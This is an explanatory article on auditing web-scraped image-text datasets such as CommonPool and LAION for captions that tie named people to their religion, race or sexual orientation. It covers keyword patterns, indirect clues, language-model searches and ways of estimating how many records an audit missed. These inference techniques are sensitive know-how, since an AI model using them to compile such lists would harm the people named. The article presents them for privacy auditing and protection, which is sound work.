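Some of the 168 documents state the person's religion, race or ethnicity. Others give a disability, a criminal record, marital status or the number of children. Physical addresses appear in 112 of the documents, and 11 of these are explicitly home addresses. A few documents also expose information about the applicant's relatives, such as the father's name or the children's dates of birth.

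A résumé with the line "Religion: Methodist" under Odrick Pellswain's name is itself a linked record. It's unclear whether the auditors included documents like this in their 142, so adding the two estimates could count some records twice.

The addresses on the résumés are most often in India and the United States, and a substantial number are in the European Union. Many applicants probably posted their own résumés to find work. But 134 of the 168 pictures came from three domains, belonging to the search engine Bing, the image-sharing site Pinterest and the presentation site SlideShare. Twenty of the résumés were duplicates across image hosts. An applicant who gets a job and deletes the original may not know that the copies exist.

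## Disclosures that contain none of the keywords

The caption "Ivo Marrendale and his husband at the Tarnley fair" discloses nearly as much as "Ivo Marrendale, who is gay", but it contains none of the example terms that Hong and colleagues give for sexual orientation. A search for those terms would miss it even if the software had detected the name, so better name detection and OCR wouldn't help.

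### Spouses, ceremonies and congregations

Adding "his husband" and "her wife" to the list would catch the simplest captions about same-sex couples. It would still miss "Bram Hollowick with husband Ivo Marrendale", where only a first name shows that the person with a husband is a man, and "Ivo Marrendale and Bram Hollowick cut their wedding cake". To find captions like these, software has to infer people's sex from their first names, and it will often be wrong for names like Robin. Auditors should label the matches as disclosing a same-sex relationship rather than a particular orientation, because a man with a husband may be gay or bisexual.

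Religious ceremonies are easier to search for. Each of these invented patterns would find disclosures that the name of a faith would miss:

| Pattern | Finds | False match to expect |
|---|---|---|
| `\bhis husband\b` | Ivo Marrendale and his husband at the fair | Tess Quillory with her brother and his husband |
| `\bbar mitzvah\b` | Noam Dovrenay at his bar mitzvah | Odrick Pellswain bakes for a bar mitzvah |
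| `\bfirst communion\b` | Lucia Vellacourt after her first communion | First communion dress, photo by Tess Quillory |
| `\bhajj\b` | Samir Aldenholt returns from the hajj | Bram Hollowick's lecture on the history of the hajj |

A caption about a religious ceremony may reveal a named person's religion, depending on their part in it. A boy who has a bar mitzvah is Jewish, but his guests and the baker may not be. Many of these captions will be about children, because families like to photograph such occasions.

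Congregations are harder to search for, since no list can include all their names. Anyone in Tarnley may know that "Orla Fennimarsh, elder at Ebenezer" refers to a chapel, but the caption contains no keyword that a search pattern would match. A current language model would probably detect the reference if asked whether the caption implies someone's religion.

### Captions in other languages

Some captions in other languages contain a direct equivalent of a keyword. The Spanish caption "Mirela Tandovar, judía, en su taller" means "Mirela Tandovar, Jewish, in her studio". An auditor who adds "judía" to the keyword list will also get recipes, because the word also means "bean".

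Other captions disclose something that an English translation would lose. The German "Ivo Marrendale mit seinem Partner" shows that the partner is male, because a female partner would be a "Partnerin". In English, "Ivo Marrendale with his partner" could refer to a man or a woman. Someone translating an English keyword list is unlikely to include a word as ordinary as "Partner".

This may be the largest gap of all, since Hong and colleagues reviewed only English text, which makes up a minority of CommonPool's captions.

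### Dress and symbols

A caption might read "Samira Voldane, chief accountant" while the photograph shows her in a hijab, a sign of her religion that the text doesn't mention. A turban, a crucifix on a chain or a rainbow badge can also disclose a named person's religion or sexual orientation.

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) found that people describing pictures often mention ethnicity when someone wears traditional dress, such as a Scotsman in a kilt. It points out that people wear these clothes partly to show that they belong to a group.

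But what a person wears can be misleading. A tourist may cover her hair to visit a mosque, and many straight people wear rainbow badges. An auditor who includes pictures should note exactly what the person is wearing and count these records separately from those with a written statement.

### Names in image addresses

Image addresses often end in a file name that someone typed. A picture captioned "The happy couple" might have the file name `ivo-marrendale-bram-hollowick-wedding.jpg`. Hong and colleagues searched only captions and OCR text for names and sensitive attributes.

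Searching the web addresses as well would take little extra work. The auditor would first replace hyphens and underscores with spaces. NER would probably still work badly, because file names are usually in lower case and have no sentence around them. A folder or site name can also indicate the attribute, for example if the picture is in a folder called `confirmation-class`.

Human Rights Watch reviewed part of LAION-5B by hand in 2024 and found the names of some of the children pictured in captions or image URLs. It looked at fewer than 6,000 of the dataset's 5.85 billion records (less than 0.0001%) and found 170 photographs of children from Brazil. A second review of similar size found 190 photographs of children from Australia. These counts can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, because Human Rights Watch looked for children from particular countries and didn't sample at random.

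LAION confirmed that the Brazilian photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. Removing a record from the table doesn't remove the photograph from its original website or from copies of the dataset that people have already downloaded.

### Names and locations inside the image file

Many image files contain Exif tags, which are hidden notes about the picture. A camera may add the time and place automatically, and people can add other details by hand. CommonPool's download script extracts these tags from every picture and saves them with the dataset. Hong and colleagues found that many of the tags for the artist and the camera's owner give a person's full name, though they sometimes name a company or photography studio.

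About 102,000 images in the auditors' sample had a location tag. The download had garbled these tags, so the auditors extracted them again for a random 5,000 images. Of these 5,000, 28.6% had an exact latitude and longitude, and about 6% of those also had a full name in their tags.

That works out at roughly 86 images with both. At the same rate, the sample of 12.8 million records would contain about 1,750 such images, and the whole of CommonPool about 1.75 million (1.4 to 2.1 million, allowing for sampling error). This is about 12 times the estimate for linked records.

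A name paired with a location isn't a linked record, because it doesn't state the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. But California's and Oregon's privacy acts both list precise location itself as sensitive. Oregon's act counts a location as precise if accurate to within 1,750 feet.

The name in these tags is usually the photographer's, not that of the person in the picture. If a photograph taken at a mosque is tagged with Odrick Pellswain's name, the record shows only that his camera was probably there once. A series of photographs taken there every Friday would suggest much more about his religion.

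### One person in two records

Two records can together disclose the same information as a linked record, even if neither is one. Suppose one photograph appears twice, with the captions "Ivo Marrendale opens the Tarnley fair" and "Gay couple at the Tarnley fair". The audit discards the first because it has no keyword and the second because it has no name.

CommonPool's removal of duplicates would keep both records because their captions differ. But the dataset also stores a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file. An auditor can use the hashes to group identical files, then search all the captions in each group together. This won't work for a resized or cropped copy, because a changed file generally has a different hash.

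Connecting different photographs of the same person is harder. Matching by name will mix up people who share a name. Matching by face would work better, but the auditor would have to run face recognition on people to learn about their religion or sexuality.

LAION-5B's makers offered a tool for searching its images by text, partly so that people could find pictures of themselves. Hong and colleagues point out that others could use it to gather information about someone. The website is no longer accessible, but anyone can still run the code, including people with bad intentions.

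### Whose race the captions mention

Captions usually don't mention race, and they mention it far more often for some groups than for others. Linguists call a category "marked" if people tend to name it and "unmarked" if they take it for granted. According to *Marked Personas* (2023), texts from the United States typically don't mention the race of white people but often mention the race of others.

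*Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) looks for this habit in about 30,000 photographs, each described by five paid online workers. Of the 697 pictures with the word "baby" in a description, 504 showed white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. At least one worker mentioned race or skin colour when describing 5 of the pictures of white babies (1%), 3 of those of Asian babies (5%) and 4 of those of Black babies (11%). These numbers are small, and a few of the mentions were about the baby's mother.

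Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found an even bigger gap in a larger study, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They searched the captions of COCO, another widely used collection, for racial terms and read the ambiguous matches by hand. Caption writers mentioned race for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, which is 18 times as often. Both rates are estimates, because Zhao and colleagues had labelled skin colour in a different part of COCO and assumed that the mix of people was the same. Of the captions that called someone white, 26.9% also mentioned a person of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

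Different writers leave out different details. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that Dutch and German workers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with another person in the picture. They also describe earlier work in which Chinese writers called a woman "middle-aged" where English-speaking writers had called her "Asian". Japanese writers often added "foreign" to descriptions of mostly European and American photographs.

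#### Captions written for the web

The workers in these studies were describing strangers, whereas someone who captions a photo on the web may know the person in it. Some indirect evidence suggests that web captions follow the same pattern. CLIP was trained on captions collected online, and *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested which descriptions it matches to photographs of faces. In three collections, "a photo of a person" was a better match than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces. In two of the collections, the neutral wording was the better match much less often for other groups.

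For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud, including its image descriptions. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Of the 22 who regularly posted photographs, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities in the descriptions, and even they didn't do so every time. Most of the others thought their friends already knew what they looked like, though 16 said they would consider describing their appearance if the post was about their identity.

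When the writer couldn't check how someone identified, 24 of the 25 preferred a description of visible details, such as skin tone, to a racial label. A considerate writer might therefore choose "a woman with dark brown skin", which matches none of the race keywords Hong and colleagues give as examples.

Bennett and colleagues also suggest that a name alone may be enough if the audience knows the person well. They add that publicity for music or films may give both the name and a description. If web writers do much the same, linked records will be more common in publicity and in articles about identity than in family photographs. This fits the CommonPool audit, which found many celebrities and news pictures.

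#### What this does to comparisons

An audit finds roughly N × m × s records for a group. N is the number of records that name members of the group, m is the share of those records that state the attribute, and s is the share of those statements that the search finds. A difference between two groups' totals can therefore come from any or all of these three numbers.

The rate at which captions mention race (m) can have a very large effect on how many captions state a named person's race. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent race of people in that dataset. The software labelled about four times as many people white as Black. If named people were in the same proportion and captions mentioned race at the rates found in COCO, the dataset would have 4.5 times as many captions stating that a named person is Black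 as stating that one is white (0.54 ÷ (4 × 0.03)).

Missed names have the opposite effect, but a much smaller one. If Presidio misses 9.5% of Black people's full names and 7.7% of white people's, as it did for members of Congress, the ratio falls from 4.5 to 4.4.

This result would accurately count the people whose race is stated in a caption. Those people do face an extra risk, because a text search for a racial term will find them. But the result would be a badly wrong guide to who is in the dataset.

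None of these studies measured mentions of religion or sexual orientation, though the same habit probably affects both. For example, "Odrick Pellswain and his wife" suggests that he is heterosexual, but few people would see it as a disclosure.

### Indirect disclosure in European law

EU law protects sensitive information that is implied as well as stated. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published much of this information online. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing a partner's name in this way counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

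The GDPR's wording had left this open. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or religious beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could have meant only direct statements. The Court took the broader view because a narrow reading would have weakened the protection the article is meant to give.

By the same reasoning, the caption "Ivo Marrendale and his husband" is as sensitive as one containing the word "gay". An audit that counts only explicit words will therefore find fewer records than EU law protects. The reasoning also seems to apply to "Odrick Pellswain and his wife", since heterosexuality is a sexual orientation too.

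Critics object that almost any record about a person then becomes sensitive. A surname can hint at ethnicity, a first name at religion, and a photograph at both. If the strictest rules apply to nearly everything, organisations may stop taking them seriously, and the rules will no longer give special protection to the people who need it most.

One reply is that a hint isn't enough. The Lithuanian declaration asked for a spouse or partner, so the name left little doubt. A surname is much weaker evidence, because people also get surnames through marriage, adoption and distant ancestors. Drawing the line there seems most sensible, although the ruling doesn't specify how certain the deduction has to be.

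Another reply is that whether data is sensitive depends on what an organisation does with it. A list of surnames might be ordinary data in a phone book but sensitive data for a company that sorts customers by likely ethnicity. However, the Court ruled in a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21) that the prohibition applies whether or not the company intended to obtain sensitive information, and whether or not the information is correct.

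Others accept the broad reading and its consequences because people who want to harm a minority can act on a deduction as easily as on a statement, and because the GDPR has exceptions for legitimate uses. But it is hard to see which exception would cover a web-scraped dataset that includes millions of people who have never heard of it.

An auditor can count explicit statements, near-certain deductions (from "his husband" or a boy's own bar mitzvah, for example) and weaker hints separately, without settling this argument. A lawyer can then add up the totals for whichever categories the law in question covers.

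### Attributes guessed by models

Software can also guess an attribute that nobody wrote down. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which vision-language models inferred private information about people from images, sometimes when the person wasn't in the picture.

Girrbach and colleagues used a detector to draw a box around each person in LAION-400M's images as part of a study of bias in the dataset. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels and labeled the remaining boxes, almost 200 million, by apparent race or ethnicity.

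To train the classifier that produced these labels, the researchers collected pictures whose captions contained the name of a country or an ethnic term. Three vision-language models then guessed the race of the person in each box, and the researchers kept a box only if all three guesses matched the caption's keyword. They kept 33.5% of the million boxes collected for "Black" but only 2.7% of the million collected for "Latino". Some boxes may have been dropped because the models were told to answer only if they were sure, or because the keyword did not describe the person pictured. For example, a caption that mentions Mexico may be about a tourist.

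The finished classifier was right on 87% of its test images, but the three models had already agreed on most of these. On a harder test of 648 images labelled by two people, the classifier's average agreement with them was a kappa of 0.638. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654, so much of the uncertainty comes from the task itself. The classifier marked more than half of all the boxes "unclear".

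General-purpose models can be much less reliable for some groups than for others. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how often two models gave the expected label for photographs of faces. For one of them, LLaVA, the table also shows results for pictures that included more of the background.

| Labelled group | LLaVA, close crop | LLaVA, more background | Qwen2.5-VL, close crop |
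|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 98.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% |
| Black | 88.7% | 83.8% | 88.0% |
| White | 79.6% | 62.0% | 86.6% |
| Indian | 73.2% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Latino | 24.3% | 51.8% | 21.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 22.2% | 33.1% | 48.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.5% | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| All | 56.5% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

LLaVA's score for Latino faces more than doubled when the images showed a wider view, while its score for white faces fell by almost 18 points. The people were the same, so its predictions depended partly on their surroundings. Newer models may well do better, but a more accurate prediction about appearance doesn't establish how someone identifies. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) gives the same warning about labels from human annotators.

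#### Why a guess is different from a statement

A caption that states someone's religion has an author and usually a source page, and the person it describes may have chosen to share the information. Someone can check the statement with the author or ask for a correction. A model's guess has no author or source page, and the person it describes did not choose to share it. The same error can also affect millions of pictures at once. If someone believes the guess and acts on it, it may harm the person as much as a caption would.

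According to Hong and colleagues, the definition of personal information in California privacy law explicitly includes inferences about a person, so it can cover a label that a company generates itself.

Girrbach and colleagues stress that their labels describe only how people appear, and they prohibit uses such as surveillance and commercial profiling. They provide the race labels only on request because they are sensitive. Each annotation includes its image's ID in LAION-400M, so anyone who has the labels could look up the image's caption, find a name and link it to the labels, even if nobody had written that information about the person before.

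The restriction is incomplete because the researchers decided to publicly release their machine-written descriptions of the same people. One published example mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire", which conveys much of what the restricted label would.

For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't use a classifier to fill in attributes that the text leaves out. Using one only for group totals, with no names attached, would be safer. The totals could help estimate N in the formula above, but only roughly, because many of the labels would be "unclear".

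Captions can also contain guesses by the people who wrote them. Van Miltenburg found that workers called dark-skinned people "African-American" wherever the photograph came from. In the later study of three languages, a German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

Captioning software has made similar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found racial or cultural terms in 14 of one model's captions. The human captions for ten of those pictures contained no such terms. One of the model's captions wrongly called a group of people "indians". Such captions are probably rare in CommonPool, whose web snapshots end in 2022, but newer datasets are likely to contain more machine-written text. If a website adds a person's name to one of these captions, a keyword audit will count the model's prediction as a stated fact.

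## Estimating how many linked records were missed

Reading the matches by hand can't show how many linked records the search missed. The 142 linked records confirmed in the CommonPool sample could be most of those it contains or only a small part. Experience with other keyword searches suggests that the people running them can't tell which is true.

### The lawyers who thought they had found most of it

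*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how well searches worked in STAIRS, an IBM program for searching the full text of documents. In the late 1970s, the City of San Francisco was suing the contractors who had built BART, the Bay Area's rail network, and one defendant had put almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into the program.

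Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

The lawyers had little reason to be suspicious, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant. They could see the search's precision but not its recall. Searching for themselves didn't help much, as the lawyers averaged 15.2% recall on five requests and the paralegals 10.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

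The searches missed documents mostly because the documents used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and people who might be to blame tended to choose the milder words. For another request, the original search used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They also traced one piece of equipment through five different names, from "trap correction" to "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours only because they ran out of time.

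The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Blair (1996) recalls in *STAIRS Redux* that IBM had claimed a recall of 80–90%, based on its internal studies. He also quotes the computer scientist Gerard Salton, who argued in 1986 that the measured result was typical of working systems and even rather good.

Later tests on a much bigger collection support Salton's first point. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, had a legal track that used 6.9 million documents from tobacco companies. Lawyers negotiated a search for each request in a set of invented lawsuits. Oard, Hedin and colleagues (2008) report in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* that the final negotiated searches had an average recall of 24%, compared with 22% the year before. Recall for single requests ranged from 0.1% to 88%, though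 these figures are rough. The searches proposed by the plaintiffs' side averaged 43% recall but returned more than five times as many documents.

Low recall can be avoided. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which four teams searched the tobacco documents for material about marketing cigarettes in shops. One team reached a recall of 62%, while the other three stayed below 20%. The team with the highest recall had spent the most time asking the lawyer in charge what counted as relevant, but four teams are too few to show that this caused the better result.

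Keyword audits probably find much more than a fifth of plain English statements, even though the lawyers found only a fifth of the documents they wanted. The lawyers were looking for documents on a subject, which people can discuss in many ways, but there are few ways to state that someone is a Methodist without using that word. For indirect disclosures such as "his husband", the lawyers' result is a better guide.

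### How the losses multiply

Suppose the CommonPool sample contains 1,000 pictures whose visible text gives a person's full name and religion. The auditor can find one of them only if the picture is still online, the OCR software reads the first name, surname and keyword correctly, and the keyword is on the auditor's list.

In April 2025, 78.6% of the pictures could still be downloaded. PaddleOCR read 68.4% of the words in the auditors' test, so if its errors on different words are independent, it reads all three words correctly 32% of the time (0.684³). Nobody has measured what share of disclosures the word list covers, so the table assumes half.

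| Requirement | Share that passes | Pictures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The picture downloads | 78.6% | 786 |
| OCR reads all three words | 32% | 252 |
| The keyword is on the list | 50% (assumed) | 126 |

The search therefore finds about 13% of these records, although no single step looks especially bad. This estimate leaves out some losses, because the NER model will miss some names that OCR has read correctly and the two-word rule will remove others.

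Blair and Maron used the same arithmetic to explain their own result. In their example, a search requires two words. The searcher thinks of the first word with a probability of 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with a probability of 0.7. For the second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying all four gives a 0.126 probability of finding a relevant document, which is close to the figure above only by coincidence. If a search requires five words and every probability is 0.7, the result is below 0.03.

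Adding a requirement to the search, such as a name of exactly two words, causes this problem, but adding keywords doesn't, because a record only has to match one of them.

#### Why 13% is probably too low for reading errors alone

The 32% figure is right only if the software is no more likely to misread a word after misreading the previous one. That is doubtful, because reading errors cluster in certain pictures.

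In the extreme case, the software reads every word in 68.4% of the pictures and nothing in the rest. It then reads all three words 68.4% of the time, and the search finds 27% of the records (0.786 × 0.684 × 0.5). If names are as easy to read as other words, the search probably finds between 13% and 27% of the records. Names may be harder to read, since OCR software can guess a half-legible "minister" more easily than a half-legible "Pellswain".

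If the caption gives the name and the word "gay" appears only on a banner in the picture, the software has to read just that one word, and the result is again 27%.

#### Captions

When the name and keyword are both in the caption, the search needs neither a working link nor OCR, so the remaining losses come from name detection and the word list. Presidio missed about one full name in ten when Mansfield and colleagues tested it on members of Congress. At that rate, with a word list that covers half of the disclosures, the search would find 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the linked records in captions.

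If the CommonPool auditors counted only records whose pictures they could see, as seems likely, the figure falls to about 35%.

#### The ultrasound figure

The figure that Lohanimit and colleagues measured already includes OCR mistakes, so also multiplying by the name recall of 0.35 from the ultrasound study would count the same errors twice. It would lower the 13% for text in pictures to about 4%.

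An auditor can use either 0.35 or the factor for reading the two name words, but not both. Using 0.35 gives 0.786 × 0.35 × 0.684 × 0.5, or about 9%. Unlike the 13% estimate, this includes name detection. But the ultrasound study used a weaker OCR tool, so the result may be too low for CommonPool.

### Correcting the count

If an auditor knows the recall, the correction is a single division:

true count = confirmed count ÷ recall

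Nobody knows the recall of the CommonPool audit. The table below illustrates what its 142 records would imply at three possible recall values.

| Assumed recall | Linked records in the sample | Missed by the audit | Linked records in all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 284 | 142 | 284,000 |
| 0.25 | 568 | 426 | 568,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,420 | 1,278 | 1,420,000 |

A small error in estimated recall matters more when recall is low. If an auditor believes recall is 0.5 and it is really 0.4, the corrected count is too low by 71 records. If the auditor believes recall is 0.2 and it is really 0.1, the count is too low by 710.

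When the count is scaled up, its sampling error grows by the same factor. The 142 records had a 95% range of 120 to 167, so at a recall of 0.25 the range for the full dataset is about 480,000 to 668,000. This range treats the recall of 0.25 as exact, which it won't be.

Using one recall figure for the whole audit also ignores the difference between captions and pictures. Hong and colleagues don't say how many of the 142 records came from each. Suppose 100 came from captions, with a recall of 45%, and 42 from text in pictures, with a recall of 13%. The corrected counts are 222 and 323, or 545 in total. In this example, pictures supply less than a third of the records found but well over half of the estimated total, and the auditor is least sure of their recall. Publishing the two counts separately would take little extra work and would let others redo the correction when better recall figures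 appear.

The correction also depends on what the auditor is trying to count. A list of English keywords might cover 80% of explicit English statements but only a small share of all disclosures across all languages. The auditor can report either figure as recall, as long as the report says which set of disclosures it was measured against.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged records

The most direct way to estimate how many linked records a search missed is to read a random sample of the records it didn't flag, count the linked ones, and scale that count up to all the unflagged records. But linked records are so rare that a small sample gives almost no information about how many were missed.

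In the bottom row of the table, the audit missed about 1,280 of the 12.8 million records, or one in 10,000. An auditor who reads 3,000 unflagged records has about a 74% chance of finding none of the missed ones ((1 − 1/10,000)^3,000).

Finding no linked records in a sample of *n* records would rule out very little, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 3,000 records, that is one in 1,000, or 12,800 missed records in the CommonPool sample, which would put the audit's recall as low as 1%.

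At a rate of one find per 10,000 records, the auditor has to read 100,000 records to expect ten finds. At ten seconds each, that takes about 280 hours. Ten finds would still give only a rough estimate, since the number missed could be between about 600 and 2,400.

#### Sampling where the missed records are likely to be

An auditor can find missed records much faster by reading only the 1.3 million captions in which Presidio detected a name. If all 1,280 missed records are among them, the rate rises to about one in 1,000, and the auditor can expect to find ten by reading about 10,000 captions, which takes less than a week.

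These finds would show which words the keyword list lacks, but not how many names Presidio missed, because every caption in this group has a detected name. To estimate that number, the auditor needs a second sample from the other 11.5 million captions.

Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 captions with a detected name and finds ten linked records, then reads 5,000 captions without a detected name and finds none. The estimate from the first sample is 1,300 missed records. The estimate from the second is zero, but the sample is compatible with as many as 6,900. Almost all the uncertainty comes from captions without a detected name, because that group is larger and linked records are rarer in it.

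Researchers face the same trade-off in legal searches. The 2010 article by Oard and colleagues describes grouping documents by which teams had flagged them, then sampling more heavily from the groups likely to contain relevant documents. The sample still included some documents that no team had flagged. Estimates for that group were less precise, but leaving it out would have meant assuming it contained nothing relevant.

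For most of the lawyers' requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so Blair and Maron sampled only from parts of the collection that they expected to contain many relevant ones. They didn't count any relevant documents elsewhere, so their estimate of 20% average recall is a maximum.

An auditor can do something similar with captions that contain a name and a suggestive word that isn't on the list, such as "chapel", "husband" or "pilgrimage". This takes little effort and can reveal missing keywords. The number of missed records found this way is a minimum, and the auditor shouldn't scale it up to the whole dataset.

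#### Mistakes by the reader

The reader's errors also matter more when linked records are rare. Someone who wrongly accepts one caption in 5,000 will report 20 false finds in a sample of 100,000 that contains only 10 real ones. A second person should therefore check every find. In the 2008 TREC test that Oard and colleagues describe, teams challenged 966 of 13,500 first judgments, and the lawyers in charge overturned 762 of those.

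Checking the linked records a reader found doesn't recover those the reader skipped out of boredom. Blair and Maron's method offers some protection. They mixed search results with samples of the rejected material, so the lawyers didn't know which they were judging. An auditor can likewise add some confirmed linked records to the unflagged ones without telling the reader which they are. If the reader spots 18 of 20, the recall of the reading is roughly 90%.

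### Comparing two searches

Auditors can estimate the recall of one search by running a second, without reading 100,000 captions. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They mark some fish, release them, then make another catch and count how many have marks.

Suppose a second search of the CommonPool sample, using a different method, finds 400 linked records, and 100 of these are among the original 142. The first search therefore found 100 of the second search's 400 records, or 25%. If those 400 are typical of all linked records, the first search also found 25% of the total, which makes the total 142 ÷ 0.25 = 568. In general:

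total = (finds in search 1 × finds in search 2) ÷ finds in both

The two searches together have found 442 different records (142 + 400 − 100). The estimate implies that another 126 escaped both.

A standard formula puts the 95% range for the total at roughly 515 to 620. That range is misleadingly narrow because it accounts only for chance variation in the overlap and assumes that the two searches are independent.

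#### Shared blind spots

Independence here means that the second search is as likely to find a record the first one missed as one it found. Real searches tend to find the same easy records. Almost any search will find a short English caption such as "Ivo Marrendale, who is gay", but almost none will find a faded poster. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the searches were independent, so the estimate is too low.

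Suppose the sample also contains 300 linked records in Turkish and Polish, and both searches work only in English. The three counts are still 142, 400 and 100, so the estimate is still 568, although the true total is 868. No calculation based on the three counts can detect the difference.

The most obvious mistake would be to make this estimate by running Presidio again with a longer word list. The second search would be useful, but it would miss every name that Presidio missed the first time, so the overlap between the two searches would measure only the effect of the keywords.

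Two searches can also overlap too little if one is good at captions and the other at text in pictures. Each will then find records that the other was unlikely to find, and the estimate will be too high. The auditor can avoid this by calculating separate estimates for captions and for pictures. Both searches should also cover the same 12.8 million records, and the same people should check the matches by the same rules. Otherwise a disagreement over whether a Pride picnic counts as a match will look like a missed record.

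Only one of the two searches needs to be equally likely to find any linked record. Suppose the keyword list has no word for Quakers, so the first search misses all of them. A second search that finds 70% of all linked records, Quakers included, will find about 70% of the first search's 142. Dividing the second search's 400 finds by 0.70 again gives about 570, which is correct despite the gap in the keyword list. The auditor should therefore focus on making the second search even across groups, and worry less about gaps in the first.

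### A language model as the second search

Language models are good candidates for the second search because they don't need a word list. An auditor can prompt one to flag captions that state or clearly imply a named person's religion, race or sexual orientation, such as "Orla Fennimarsh, a Quaker" or "Bram Hollowick with husband Ivo Marrendale". The model can do this in many languages.

In related tasks, recall was an encouraging 93% for GPT-5.5 on the police reports in Walia and colleagues (2026), but only 72% for GPT-5 on the lookalike names in Pham and colleagues (2025). Presidio probably has difficulty with many of the same names, so the two searches would miss some of the same records.

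Vision-language models can search the pictures directly, without a separate OCR step. The model that Chen and colleagues trained had a recall of 98% for names that they had printed onto photographs themselves. On real photographs, its F1 score for names fell to 0.72. They don't report precision and recall separately, but if the two were about equal, the model found roughly seven names in ten. That would be a clear improvement on the losses calculated above. Neither method can search the 21.4% of pictures that no longer download.

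#### False alarms

Linked records are so rare that even a model with a low error rate can return mostly false matches. If a model wrongly flags one caption in 1,000, it will produce 12,800 false matches in the CommonPool sample. If it also finds 400 correct matches, its precision will be 3%. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 37 hours to read all 13,200 matches.

That is manageable for the sample but not for the full dataset. A stronger model could check the first model's matches before anyone reads them, though it would also reject some real ones. The auditor should count those as misses when estimating the first model's recall. They don't bias the two-search estimate as long as the stronger model is no more likely to reject a real match that the keyword search missed than one that the keyword search found.

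#### What it would cost

Providers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Suppose the instructions and one caption come to 200 tokens, and the model costs $0.50 per million tokens. Searching the 12.8 million captions in the sample would then cost:

12.8 million × 200 × $0.50 ÷ 1 million = $1,280

A picture might use 1,000 tokens, so searching the ten million available pictures at the same price per token would cost about $5,000. The price and the token counts are both assumptions, and the models' answers would add a little to the cost. Searching all of CommonPool would cost a thousand times more, or about $1.3 million for the captions and $5 million for the pictures.

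An auditor could also run a small model on rented or borrowed hardware. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They found that 100,000 of their 50 million training examples were enough. They don't report how much the model costs to run per picture.

It is better to run the second search on the whole sample, for a few thousand dollars, than to save money by searching only part of it. A random tenth would contain about 14 of the 142 confirmed records, and if both searches found only about ten of those, the overlap would be too small for a useful estimate. Searching only the 1.3 million captions with a detected name would cut the cost by 90%, but the second search would then depend on Presidio, as the first did.

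The records that only the model found are also the best source of new keywords, much like the 26 terms that Blair and Maron added to the lawyers' three. The auditor should calculate the two-search estimate before adding these keywords to the list, because adding them will make the two searches overlap more, and the estimate will fall towards the number of records already found.

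## Protecting the people found, and acting on the result

A finished audit leaves the auditor with a file that names people and gives the religion, race or sexual orientation of each. Someone who wants to harass gay people or Muslims would find this file far more useful than the dataset itself.

### Keeping the list safe

Hong and colleagues kept the images they studied on a secure server, along with any information that could lead someone back to those images. Such information is easy to forget, but because CommonPool is public, anyone can use a row number, image address or image hash to find the original caption. Sharing a spreadsheet that contains only row numbers and the word "gay" therefore discloses as much as sharing one with names.

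Only the people reviewing the matches need access to the file, and the auditor should set a date for deleting it. Sending flagged records to a commercial language model gives them to the company that runs it, so a model on the auditor's own hardware is safer for the final review.

Publishing totals instead of records protects people as long as the totals are large. Some readers will recognize the person behind a total such as "One Quaker, from a local news site in Tarnley". An auditor can report the larger faiths separately and combine the small ones into a single total.

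Changing only the name in an example isn't enough, because a search engine can still match the rest of the text to the original page. The CommonPool auditors used what internet researchers call heavy disguise. With this method, "Baker Odrick Pellswain, a Methodist, outside his shop in Tarnley" might become "Tailor Bram Hollowick, a Presbyterian, by his garden gate". The auditor should also check that the new text doesn't describe another real person.

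University researchers in the United States usually submit studies involving people to an institutional review board. The CommonPool auditors' board decided that their audit wasn't human subjects research because the data came from the web. It took the same view of their looking up job applicants on LinkedIn. The auditors write that a board's approval doesn't make a study ethical, and they recommend that boards reconsider such exemptions. In the EU, an auditor also needs a legal basis for handling sensitive data. The GDPR has an exception for scientific research, which requires safeguards such as those above.

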